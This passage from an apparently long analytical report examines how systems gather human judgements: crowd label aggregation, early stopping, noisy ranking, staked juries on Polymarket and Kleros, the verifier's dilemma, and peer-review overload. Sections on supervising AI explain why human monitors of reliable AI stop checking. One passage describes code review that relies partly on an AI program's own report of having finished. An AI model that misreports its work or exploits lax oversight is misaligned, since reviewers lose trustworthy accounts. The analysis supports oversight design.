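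The method keeps a separate table of error rates for each judge, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls a confusion matrix. If a strict judge often rejects good submissions but seldom accepts bad ones, the method treats that judge's rejections as weak evidence and acceptances as strong evidence, so the strictness does little harm.

Dawid and Skene's method has to assume that, once the true answer is fixed, judges make mistakes independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful. But when most judges share a mistake, the provisional answers contain it too, so the method rates those judges as reliable and gives less weight to the few who were right.

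The original method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same on every item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each judge.

Karger and colleagues worked out how many judgements such methods need. They summarise a crowd by a number q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its members, where p is the probability that a member is right. Someone who guesses contributes 0 to that average, someone who is always right contributes 1, and someone who is right 70% of the time contributes 0.16. To reduce the share of wrong verdicts to ε, their own weighting method needs a number of judgements per item proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for the worst possible mix of judges. Majority voting can need a number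 proportional to (1/q²) × log(1/ε), so halving q can quadruple the number of judgements it needs, while only doubling the number the weighting method needs.

For example, suppose 30% of judges are always right and the rest guess, so q is 0.3. Someone who knew which judges were which would err only when every judge on an item was guessing, and then half the time. They would need seven judges per item to keep the error rate below 5%, while an unweighted majority vote would need about 27.

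Karger and colleagues' method has no advance information about who the good judges are, so it falls somewhere in between, and the proof gives little indication of where. The proof's guarantee for this crowd would require nearly 400 judgements per item. In a simulation with 1,000 items and the same mix of judges, however, the method started to beat majority voting at about five judgements per item. In a test with 28 paid workers who compared colours, it did so at around eight.

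To learn who is reliable, a system needs each judge to assess several items. The 400-judgement guarantee requires at least 1 + 1/q items per judge, which is five or more in the example. Karger and colleagues also assume that all items are equally difficult, that judges err independently and are right more often than not on average, and that the system assigns items at random. Volunteers on X choose what to rate, so someone who picks only easy notes could look more reliable than someone who takes on hard ones.

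### Stopping when the first judges agree

A system can also save judgements by collecting them one at a time. If a panel of five decides by majority, the last two votes make no difference once the first three agree. Stopping as soon as one answer has three votes gives the same verdicts as always asking five people, and takes 3.9 judgements on average if each judge is right 70% of the time.

A system can save more judgements by letting the size of the panel depend on how much the judges disagree. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that updates the probability of each answer after every vote and stops when one is probable enough. With equally reliable judges, this means stopping when one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. If the required lead is three votes and each judge is right 70% of the time, the verdict is right 93% of the time after an average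 of 6.4 judgements. A fixed panel needs 11 judges to reach 92%.

The statistician Abraham Wald published a similar test in 1945. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends Wald's test with a rule for choosing which worker to ask next.

Karger and colleagues nevertheless concluded that choosing questions in response to earlier answers brings no significant gain. They meant that, as q falls or the target becomes stricter, the number of judgements still grows in the same way, so the saving is at most a constant factor. That saving still matters when people's time is scarce, as the drop from 11 judgements to 6.4 shows. Their result also assumes that items are equally difficult and that the system can't identify judges and use them again.

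Real items differ widely in difficulty. In *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), Abraham, Alonso and colleagues examined 250,000 answers from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform, with at least 50 people answering each question. The gaps between the most common and second most common answers were spread almost evenly across a wide range. One or two people are enough to confirm that Facebook's website is relevant to a search for "facebook", but an unfamiliar site about solar storms needs more. The best workers outperformed the worst mainly on the harder questions, so it makes sense to save the best workers for those questions.

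Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, proved that when items vary in difficulty, it helps to adapt the number of judgements per item to the answers received. Their method settles the easy items after a few judgements and assigns more people to the rest. In one of their examples, half the items are clear and half look different to one in four people. Their formulas imply that, up to constant factors, a scheme that fixes the number of judgements in advance needs 60% more judgements than the adaptive one in this example.

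Early stopping can waste judgements on items that nobody can settle. In the earlier example, judges are right 90% of the time on half the items and guess on the rest. If judging stops when one answer leads by three, the easy items need 3.7 judgements on average and the others need nine, so about 70% of all judgements go to items on which judges are guessing. The overall average is 6.4 judgements, the same as if judges were right 70% of the time on every item, but only 75% of the verdicts are right instead of 93%. Limiting the number of judgements per item, and recording "undecided" when an item reaches the limit, would prevent much of this waste.

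Stopping early also gives a lot of power to whoever votes first. If the first three raters of a note are friends of its author, their agreement is weak evidence about the note, and a rule that treats their ratings as independent will stop too soon.

### Ranking items by comparison

Some systems need a ranking instead of a yes or no, for instance to decide which of 1,000 proposals to fund. People often find it easier to say which of two items is better than to give each a score. But 1,000 proposals form 499,500 pairs, which is far too many to compare.

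A judge can rank items without comparing every pair. To place a new item in a sorted list, the judge can compare it with the middle item, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Each comparison halves the remaining possibilities, so placing an item in a list of 1,000 takes about ten comparisons. Sorting n items this way takes about n × log₂ n comparisons, or about 10,000 for 1,000 items. No method that relies on comparisons can do much better, because each comparison yields at most one bit of information and specifying an order takes about n × log₂ n bits.

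Mistakes make ranking much more expensive. If each comparison is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, Gu and Xu proved that for large n the cost is n × log₂ n multiplied by

1 / I(e) + 1 / ((1 − 2e) × log₂((1 − e) / e))

Here I(e) is the information in one comparison, 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. The first term roughly covers finding each item's place, and the second covers checking that neighbours are in the right order. The multiplier is 2.3 when 10% of comparisons are wrong and 10.5 when 30% are. At the higher error rate, 1,000 items need about 104,000 comparisons. If each took 46 seconds, as comparing two pieces of music did, the judging would take more than 1,300 hours.

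This assumes that there is one correct order and that judges disagree only because they misperceive it. When people have different tastes, ranking even a short list can take many judges. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared speech programs in Indian languages. Its ranking of five programs took about 200 raters to become stable, and its ranking of seven took about 100.

Large collective rankings and opinion polls therefore work with very incomplete data. The data can be laid out as a table with a row for each judge and a column for each item. If 2,000 people take part in an online poll with 1,000 statements, the table has two million cells. Even if everyone votes on 50 statements, which is a lot to ask, 95% of the cells stay empty. The table for Community Notes is far sparser. With roughly 1.3 million contributors and the notes in Purnell's data, it would have 550 billion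 cells, and the ratings fill about one in 16,000.

Systems with such sparse tables have to infer each person's missing judgements from those of similar people. That can work well if judges see a random selection of items. If they choose which items to judge, the missing judgements may differ systematically from the recorded ones, for example because people skip items that bore or confuse them.

### Agreement across camps

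A rule that requires approval from judges who usually disagree, like the one on X, is called a bridging rule. One reason to use such a rule is that people in the same political camp tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is 0.2 within each camp and 0 between camps, ten judges from one camp count as 3.6 independent judges, while five from each of two camps count as 5.6.

The disadvantage is that judges from one camp can't stand in for judges from the other. Suppose a site requires five judgements from each camp on every submission. It has 900 judges in the larger camp and 100 in the smaller, and each makes 20 judgements a week. The smaller camp makes 2,000 judgements a week, enough for 400 submissions. The larger camp makes 18,000, but those submissions need only 2,000 of them, and the other 16,000 can't produce more verdicts. If any ten judgements were enough for a verdict, regardless of camp,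 the same 20,000 judgements would cover 2,000 submissions.

If the site can't direct its judges and they pick submissions at random, a submission will collect about 50 judgements before it gets its fifth from the smaller camp. Community Notes has no fixed quota like this because its scoring formula infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, but a note still needs support from people on both sides.

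Researchers who pay their judges can avoid the imbalance by recruiting equal numbers from each group. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and Independents among the 30 people who rated how each of several written policies applied to a set of cases. A volunteer system depends on who volunteers. In the example, adding 100 judges to the smaller camp would double the site's output from 400 verdicts a week to 800, but adding them to the larger camp would not increase it.

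## Who supplies the judgements, and what they cost

Systems attract judges in three ways. They pay wages, rely on volunteers, or let people earn money by risking their own.

### Wages, goodwill and stakes

Paid work is the easiest to expand, and when most adults can do it, the main limit is the budget. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. A buyer who wants twice as many judgements can pay for twice as many hours, and can also divide the work evenly, as in *PERSONAJUDGE*.

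Volunteers are unpaid, but nobody can order them to do more. Peer review can draw new volunteers from the people who submit papers, since they can often review too. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, found that ICLR has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021, even though submissions have grown rapidly. But since 2022, reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. This could be because experts are hurried or because new reviewers are inexperienced.

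Community Notes has far more volunteers, but each contributes much less on average. Purnell's data contains 33.6 million ratings over seven months, or about 26 for each of the roughly 1.3 million contributors, which is less than one a week. Someone who rates 20 notes an evening would pass that average in two evenings, so a small group of regulars may well supply most of the ratings.

Jurors and token holders in online courts put down a deposit and can lose some of it by voting the wrong way. One such system, UMA, settles disputes on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. When a question is due to be settled, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period and posts an equal bond. The first challenge usually just resets the question so that people can propose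 again. A further challenge can lead to a vote by holders of UMA's token, which takes 48 to 96 hours according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

This arrangement needs very few votes. Nechepurenko (2026) counted 159,447 proposals on Polymarket and 1,604 challenges, about 1%, in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*. In November 2025, 89 blockchain addresses made all 27,378 proposals on the newest version of the system, and the busiest five made 71% of them. Voting power is also concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a question. One person can own several wallets, so the real concentration may be higher.

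### The cost of a verdict

For paid judges, the cost of a verdict is

judgements per verdict × minutes per judgement × wage per minute

The table applies this to the judging times given earlier. The $60 wage for experts and the panels of five are assumptions.

| Verdict | Judgements | Minutes each | Hourly wage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a news headline | 5 | 0.6 | $12 | $0.60 |
| Rating of a community note | 10 | 1.5 | $12 | $3 |
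| Choice between two long answers | 5 | 7 | $12 | $7 |
| Approval of a code change | 1 | 30 | $60 | $30 |
| Decision on a conference paper | 4 | 300 | $60 | $1,200 |

A decision on a paper costs 2,000 times as much as a label on a headline. At these rates, the 76,139 reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting would have cost about $23 million, and four reviews for each of the next meeting's 55,972 papers would cost $67 million.

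High prices are a good reason to keep expert panels small. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time, as in the last section. Going from one judge to five then costs about $3.50 for each wrong verdict prevented if the judges are labelling headlines, and about $8,700 if they are reviewing papers. For paper reviews, going from 11 judges to 15 costs about $43,000 for each additional wrong verdict prevented.

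The real cost is higher if judges are paid for a whole shift, because they spend part of it on breaks and other duties, as the Swedish nurses did. Submitters can reduce the time judges need by preparing their work better. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author organises an argument once, while every reader who checks it has to reconstruct it. If an author spends an extra hour on a paper and this saves each of four reviewers half an hour, the total time spent on the paper falls by an hour.

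*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax" for AI-written code, which is the cost of testing, reviewing, securing and reworking the code divided by the cost of generating it. If an AI program writes a change for $2 and a maintainer's review costs $30, the review alone makes the ratio 15. If the cost of generating the change falls to $1, the ratio rises to 30, although the maintainer's work hasn't changed. Maintainers can also achieve a low ratio by approving changes unread, so a low ratio isn't necessarily a good sign.

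### Why judges skip the check

Someone paid for five minutes of attention may not give it. Suppose one submission in 100 is faulty, and a proper check takes $1 worth of effort and catches every fault. A judge who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. Checking is worth the judge's effort only if the reward for catching a fault is more than $100, or $1,000 if one submission in 1,000 is faulty. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. The rarer fraud is, the less judges gain by looking for it, and fraud becomes profitable again once they all stop looking.

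Sharing the job among several judges further weakens each judge's incentive to check. Suppose five judges decide by majority, one submission in 100 is faulty, and anyone who checks catches 80% of faults. If the other four all check, the fifth judge's check changes the verdict only when exactly two of them catch a fault and the fifth catches it too, which happens about once in 800 submissions.

Scientific reviewers seem to skip tedious checks. Looking up a reference is easy, but Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented by AI.

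Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have studied what the dilemma means for an employer who pays people to supervise an AI system. The pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A rational employer may therefore delay using better AI, drop the supervisors and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

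Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, an AI is wrong with probability p, and the employer can see whether the final answer is right but not how hard the supervisor worked. If the employer pays a fixed amount per correct answer, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. In the example with a $1 check, p is 1%, so the employer has to offer $100 per correct answer, and pays it on almost every item because almost every answer would have been correct without the check.

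More complicated pay formulas may slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues show that the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero under any rule based only on accuracy, including one that rewards agreement with other judges.

They propose that the employer deliberately show a wrong AI answer on a small share of items and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of items have planted errors, a bonus of just over $20 makes the $1 check worthwhile however accurate the AI is, and costs the employer about $1 per item on average. Judges spend 5% of their time on items whose answers the employer already knows, and the method fails if they learn to recognise those items.

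In these models, people weigh only money against effort. People do seem to save effort when they can. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people tried less hard when they saw confident AI predictions. But some volunteers care whether a note is true, and a maintainer has to deal with the consequences of a bad change, so they can value catching a fault even without a bonus.

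An employer could also fine people for the errors they miss, which would cost far less than paying large bonuses on every item. Few annotators would take a job in which one missed error cost them $100, but people who put down a stake have already agreed to be fined.

### Paying jurors to agree

Fining a judge fairly requires knowing that the judge was wrong. Kleros, an online court that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, uses the majority's vote as a substitute for the right answer. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and the others lose some of their stake. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) explains that without an incentive of this kind, a juror who cares only about money does best by flipping a coin, because studying the evidence takes effort and earns nothing.

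The scheme relies on a Schelling point, the option people choose when they want to match one another but can't communicate. If jurors expect the others to vote for the truth, voting for the truth is the best way to match them. *Accord* (2026), a design for a similar court, relies on jurors being independent and right more often than not, as Condorcet's jury theorem does.

The payment still depends on the majority and not on the truth. Suppose a juror wins $10 for matching the majority and loses $10 otherwise. Even if the evidence clearly supports A, a juror who sees a 70% chance that most of the others will vote for B earns $4 on average by voting for B and loses $4 on average by voting for A. Jurors could also all get paid with less effort by following the same simple cue, such as siding with whoever wrote the longer statement.

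Appeals give jurors some reason to resist a mistaken majority. In *Accord*, the payments for every round depend on the final ruling. If a later panel overturns an early majority, the jurors in that majority recover nothing, and a lone juror who disagreed receives that round's whole pot. This incentive helps only if later panels are more likely to be right.

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) reports experiments in which self-interested jurors reached correct verdicts when most of them were well informed and the payments were set appropriately. The experiments don't show how often real courts meet those conditions. By 2020, nobody had published a study of how often Kleros got cases wrong.

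UMA has made at least one clear mistake. In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues recount that someone proposed "yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Someone else challenged this answer, but UMA's voters confirmed it. *SoK* suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large token holders visibly back a false answer.

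Large holders may also profit directly from a false answer. Once the true outcome is clear, bets on the false one cost almost nothing, and anyone who controls the vote can buy them and make them pay out in full. Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 challenged markets and found 24 in which the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

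Liu and colleagues propose a second review by a trusted body, which could confiscate the stakes of voters who backed a false answer. Voters would then have a reason to choose the true answer and not just the one they expect the majority to choose, but the trusted body would make the final decision instead of the token holders. The first round would also need larger rewards than an estimate based on wages would suggest. Liu and colleagues estimate that if checking an answer costs each voter $1 on average, a reward of up to $120 would attract enough stake in 99% of the markets their system could secure.

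Some questions put to voters have no clear answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with more than $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. In June 2026, a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran stalled over the word "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Voters in such cases have little to base their decision on except how they expect others to read the question.

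These disputes are rare. Nechepurenko found that 99.9% of the first proposals from November 2025 that had reached a final outcome matched that outcome. But this accuracy brings back the verifier's dilemma. About one proposal in 970 was wrong, so someone who spent $1 checking each would spend about $970 to find an error, more than the whole $750 bond. Polymarket probably depends on traders who check because a false answer would cost them money, and a wiki or a scientific conference has no such group.

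### Letting more people judge

Letting anyone judge doesn't always help a system that is short of judges produce more good verdicts. Suppose a site decides each verdict by a majority vote of five people who are each right 70% of the time, so 84% of its verdicts are right. If it doubles its pool by adding people who are right 55% of the time, five people drawn at random will reach the right verdict 72% of the time, and the site will need 15 people per verdict to get back to 84%. With twice as many judges but three times as many judgements per verdict, it can produce a third fewer verdicts. Giving more weight to judges with good records would recover some of the loss, but newcomers have no records yet.

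One person can also use many accounts to pose as different judges. If an attacker owns 20% of the accounts in a pool, a random panel of five will have a majority of the attacker's accounts about 6% of the time. If the attacker owns 40%, it will happen about 32% of the time. When judges choose what to judge instead of being assigned at random, an attacker can send ten accounts to the same item. A bridging rule makes this harder, because the accounts first need convincing records on both sides.

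Real people may have AI do their judging. Naito cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting. If those reviews involved no human judgement, each paper received an average of about 3.1 human reviews instead of 3.9. The loss could be smaller, because some reviewers may have formed an opinion and asked AI to write it up.

Systems restrict who can judge to keep out fake and incompetent judges, but every restriction reduces the number of judgements they can get. Giving people votes in proportion to their stake makes fake accounts pointless, because splitting $1,000 among 100 accounts buys no extra votes. But it also excludes people who have no money to risk and gives the richest the most power. Polymarket's newest system can limit proposals to an approved list of addresses, which leaves fewer people to make them. Nechepurenko's data don't show whether the list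 caused the concentration among proposers.

An entrance test is fairer to people without money, but it takes contributors' time. If the average contributor to Community Notes had spent 20 of their 26 ratings on test items with known answers, only six would have been left for real notes. Tests therefore suit paid annotators and committed regulars much better than occasional volunteers.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

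Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of a whole economy in which AI does most of the work and people struggle to check it. Every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In the simplest version of the model, these are

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is for a machine, from 0 to 1, K combines computing power and reusable knowledge, w is the wage, and S is the checker's experience. The time before a mistake comes to light is t, which can be milliseconds for a coding error that a compiler catches but may be years for a bad venture capital investment.

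Firms automate a task when automation costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a fixed budget. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose these shares are 40% and 50%, which gives a gap of minus 10 percentage points. If K doubles, the share worth automating doubles to 80%, the share people can afford to verify stays at 50%, and the gap becomes 30 points. Even when the gap is negative, people may be unable to afford to verify some automated tasks, because the gap compares only the sizes of the two shares and not which tasks are in them.

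Firms can buy more computing power, but people need years to gain experience, and automation may take away the junior work that gives it to them. Experienced checkers may also be too expensive. If someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

A firm can profit from releasing unchecked work because it bears only part of the harm. Suppose a $30 check would prevent $100 of expected harm, of which $20 would fall on the firm. The firm gains $10 by skipping the check, and everyone else loses $80. If the law made the firm liable for more than 30% of the harm, checking would save it money. Someone who sends a software maintainer an AI-written code change without reading it has a similar incentive, since the sender may get the credit while the maintainer does the checking.

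Catalini and colleagues assume the wage, the budget and the growth of K instead of estimating them from data, so their model can't show how large the gap is. Its cost to verify is also an odd measure of a judge's time. A referee may spend five hours on a claim that takes ten years to prove wrong, but the measure counts all ten years because the model assumes the checker remains responsible throughout, which fits an insurer better than a volunteer.

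*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) analyses a model in which firms' owners can buy too much verification, rather than too little, if the amount of AI they use is fixed and their AI systems pose no common risk. Even then, society would gain if firms moved a little of their spending from AI to verification.

Tools can also lower the cost of verification. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring reveals mistakes sooner and so reduces t. But once people make a check measurable, such as by writing an automatic software test, they count it as machine work instead of verification, so human verification stays scarce in their model partly by definition.

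Gan's model treats automatic checks separately. If machines can do a share m of the checking, the share of work that gets checked is

m + (1 − m) × human capacity / human load

up to a maximum of 1. With m at 20% and enough people for half the human load, 60% of the work gets checked. If the volume doubles, this falls to 40%. With m at 60%, the same doubling reduces it only from 80% to 70%, and if machines can do all the checking, volume makes no difference.

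How far tools can raise m depends on why checking is hard. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, it should get easier as the tools improve. Cachon, in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, likewise expects better results from anything that makes inspection faster or easier. Automatic tests can show that a code change runs correctly, but they help much less in identifying correct code that solves a problem nobody has, which is Lamb's complaint.

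## When submissions grow faster than the capacity to judge them

Automatic checks and extra reviewers increase how much a system can judge, but they don't slow the growth in submissions. Naito shows that if the load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start.

### A percentage against a constant amount

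Suppose the load is W₀ today and grows at a rate g, so after t years it is W₀(1 + g)^t. Capacity is C₀ today and gains a fraction a of that starting value every year, so it becomes C₀(1 + at). The initial slack, s, is C₀ / W₀. The load catches up with capacity when

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t × ln(1 + g) = ln s + ln(1 + at)

The left side rises in a straight line. The right side starts higher if there is any slack, but it rises more and more slowly, so the left side always catches up.

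If capacity doesn't grow, a is 0 and the load catches up after ln s / ln(1 + g) years. For a site that uses half its capacity and whose load grows by 30% a year, that takes 2.6 years. Each doubling of the number of judges adds ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is also 2.6 for this site, but the second doubling takes twice as many new judges as the first. To gain ten years, the site would need almost 14 times its original capacity. Steady hiring helps a little. If the site adds judges equal to 15% of the original number every year, the load catches up after 4.7 years instead of 2.6.

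Slower growth multiplies the time available instead of adding to it. At 5% growth, the same site has 14 years. Halving growth to 15%, however, gives it only 5.0 years, slightly less than the 5.3 it would get by doubling its judges. Slowing growth compares better with adding judges when a site has more spare capacity. A site that uses a tenth of its capacity has 8.8 years at 30% growth, 11.4 if it doubles its judges, and 16.5 if it halves the growth rate.

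If capacity also compounds, at a rate h, the load catches up only if g is greater than h, and it takes ln s / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)) years. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity at 20%, the load at the half-used site reaches capacity in 8.7 years.

The mathematics is sound, but Naito assumed the growth rates instead of measuring them. The range for growth in submissions, 10 to 27% a year, comes from taking the one-time rise in output among researchers who adopted language models and spreading it over a few years. Naito also assumed that the time needed to judge each item grows by 10 to 40% a year, without direct evidence that it is growing. In 100,000 simulations with values drawn from such ranges, institutions that relied on hiring and better tools ran out of capacity after a median of five years. This result depends on the assumed ranges and isn't a forecast.

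### Why waits lengthen before capacity runs out

Queues become a problem before the load reaches capacity, because submissions arrive irregularly. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for Thursday, when six items arrive together.

In the simplest model from queueing theory, one reviewer takes items in order, items arrive at random, and the time each one needs varies widely around an average of L. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

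L × u / (1 − u)

If L is half an hour, the wait is half an hour when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, two hours at 80%, four and a half at 90% and nine and a half at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% raises the load by less than a fifth but makes the wait almost five times as long. If the load grows 30% a year, this rise takes about eight months, so a manager who sees tolerable queues at 80% may have very little time to react.

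Sharing work among reviewers delays the problem. When ten reviewers take items from one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, submissions wait about 20 minutes on average, compared with four and a half hours for one equally busy reviewer working alone. A software project doesn't get this benefit for a component that only one maintainer understands.

A system with little spare capacity also takes a long time to recover from a sudden rush of submissions. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The excess was about 1.7 months' worth of ordinary applications. If every application took the same amount of work, an office that normally uses half its capacity would clear the excess in under two months, while one that normally uses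 90% would take about 15 months.

### Backlogs, shallower judgements and closed doors

When the load stays above capacity, a system can let a backlog grow, judge less carefully or turn submissions away.

In the example from the first section, a site receives 3,000 submissions a week and judges 1,000, so its backlog grows by 2,000 a week. According to Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, the average wait equals the number of items waiting divided by the number finished per week. After ten weeks, 20,000 submissions are waiting and a new one will wait 20 weeks. After a year, the wait is two years. Even people who submit rarely and carefully wait this long, and serving people in order of arrival favours anyone who can submit a large batch at once.

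Judging each submission less thoroughly keeps the queue short, so nobody outside the system may notice the change. Reviewers short of time may also rely on a submitter's affiliation or reputation, which Naito points out puts unknown submitters at a disadvantage.

Turning submissions away protects the depth of judgement and the waiting time, but loses good work. Naito prefers to do this openly, with a published limit on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, and rules for what gets in. The limit ensures that reviewers aren't overloaded, but if demand grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, the share of demand that gets reviewed falls to 7% after ten years. Even when simulations combined limits on submissions with extra hurdles for long and complex ones, in the median case half the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year.

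### Approval without understanding

Shallow judgement also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a decision. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that responsibility requires both authority and understanding. If they are right, a decision can take effect even though nobody had both, which they call a "responsibility vacuum".

The main example is AI-written code. Suppose a change passes review and later causes damage. The reviewer approved it because the automatic tests passed. The tests worked as designed, and they relied partly on the AI program's own report that it had finished the task. Everyone followed the procedure, and the records look the same whether the reviewer studied the code or only glanced at the test results.

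Organisations usually respond to such failures by adding tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes matters worse, because a reviewer can check a list of passed tests much faster than the code itself. With more test results and no more time, the reviewer reads less code, and eventually reading the code stops being part of the job. They see only three real options. An organisation can limit the number of changes to what reviewers can understand. It can make someone answerable for a whole batch or system instead of for each change. Or it can let software approve changes, and accept liability for the results itself.

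The claim about tests is too strong. A test that shows whether a program runs can give a reviewer more time to consider whether anybody needs the program. Whether reviewers use the time that way is an empirical question.

The claim that nobody is responsible also goes too far, because a manager who asks one person to approve 3,000 changes in the time needed for 1,000 has authority over that arrangement and can easily understand what is wrong with it. The argument is more useful as a warning against blaming the reviewer. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the reviewer's position, who takes the blame for a system they couldn't really control.

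Volunteer systems have fewer options than companies. An open-source project may have no organisation that could accept liability, and open-source licences usually disclaim it. Few volunteers would agree to take responsibility for thousands of changes they haven't read, so the remaining option is to limit the number of changes.

### Peer review as a test

Scientific publishing has some of the best figures on growth in submissions. The figures for arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, come from its announcement of new submission limits, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Those for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). Gan counted the papers that ICLR reviewed.

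| Venue | Period | Submissions | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2020 to 2025 | 9,467 to 21,575 | 18% | 4.2 years |
| ICLR | 2019 to 2026 | 1,565 to 19,474 | 43% | 1.9 years |
| arXiv, September only | 2016 to 2024 | 9,869 to 20,569 | 10% | 7.5 years |
| arXiv, September only | 2024 to 2026 | 20,569 to 40,363 | 40% | 2.1 years |

Submissions to ICML, the third of the big machine-learning conferences, grew by 28%, from 9,473 in 2024 to 12,107 in 2025. At arXiv, the growth rate of submissions roughly quadrupled after 2024. This is more worrying than any single total, because anyone planning from the earlier rate would have expected the next doubling to take more than seven years.

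ICLR's record also contradicts Naito's assumption that capacity grows by a constant amount. Reviews rose from 4,764 in 2019 to 75,859 in 2026, or about 49% a year, slightly faster than papers. Reviews per paper rose from 3.0 to 3.9 by 2021 and have stayed near four. Capacity, at least when counted in reviews, therefore compounded for seven years along with the number of papers.

Peer review can keep up with submissions if they grow because more people submit, since the number of potential reviewers grows at the same rate. If they grow because each person writes more papers, each person also has to write more reviews. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories. The 55,972 submissions to ICLR's next meeting would need about 224,000 reviews at four each. If the 18,054 people who reviewed for the 2026 meeting wrote them all, each would have to write an average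 of 12.4 instead of four, which is about 62 hours of unpaid work at five hours a review.

The declines in review length and reviewers' confidence mentioned in the last section are mild. The average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, then shrank to 439 in 2026. Confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, but most of that drop had happened by 2023. Length is also a poor measure of effort now that AI writes some of the reviews.

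Gan also compared review scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. Between the 2019–2023 and 2024–2025 cohorts, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.38 for papers built around proofs and from 0.56 to 0.37 for papers built around benchmark tests. Reviewers may have become worse at recognising influential work, but the recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the two periods aren't really comparable.

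Consistency is a more direct test, and NeurIPS has measured it twice by giving some papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Committees that accepted 22.5% of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the real ones did better than chance, but not by much. In 2021 two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers. In both years, repeating the review would have replaced about half the accepted papers.

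Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, from 1,678 to 9,122, so growth alone didn't make the decisions less consistent. But peer review was already quite arbitrary before the load became extreme, so a paper's rejection was never strong evidence against it. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, when the number of papers was still growing mostly because there were more researchers.

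arXiv doesn't have the conferences' supply of reviewers. Its volunteer moderators only check whether a paper meets basic scholarly standards, a much quicker job than peer review, but the 40,363 submissions in September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

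### Open-source maintainers

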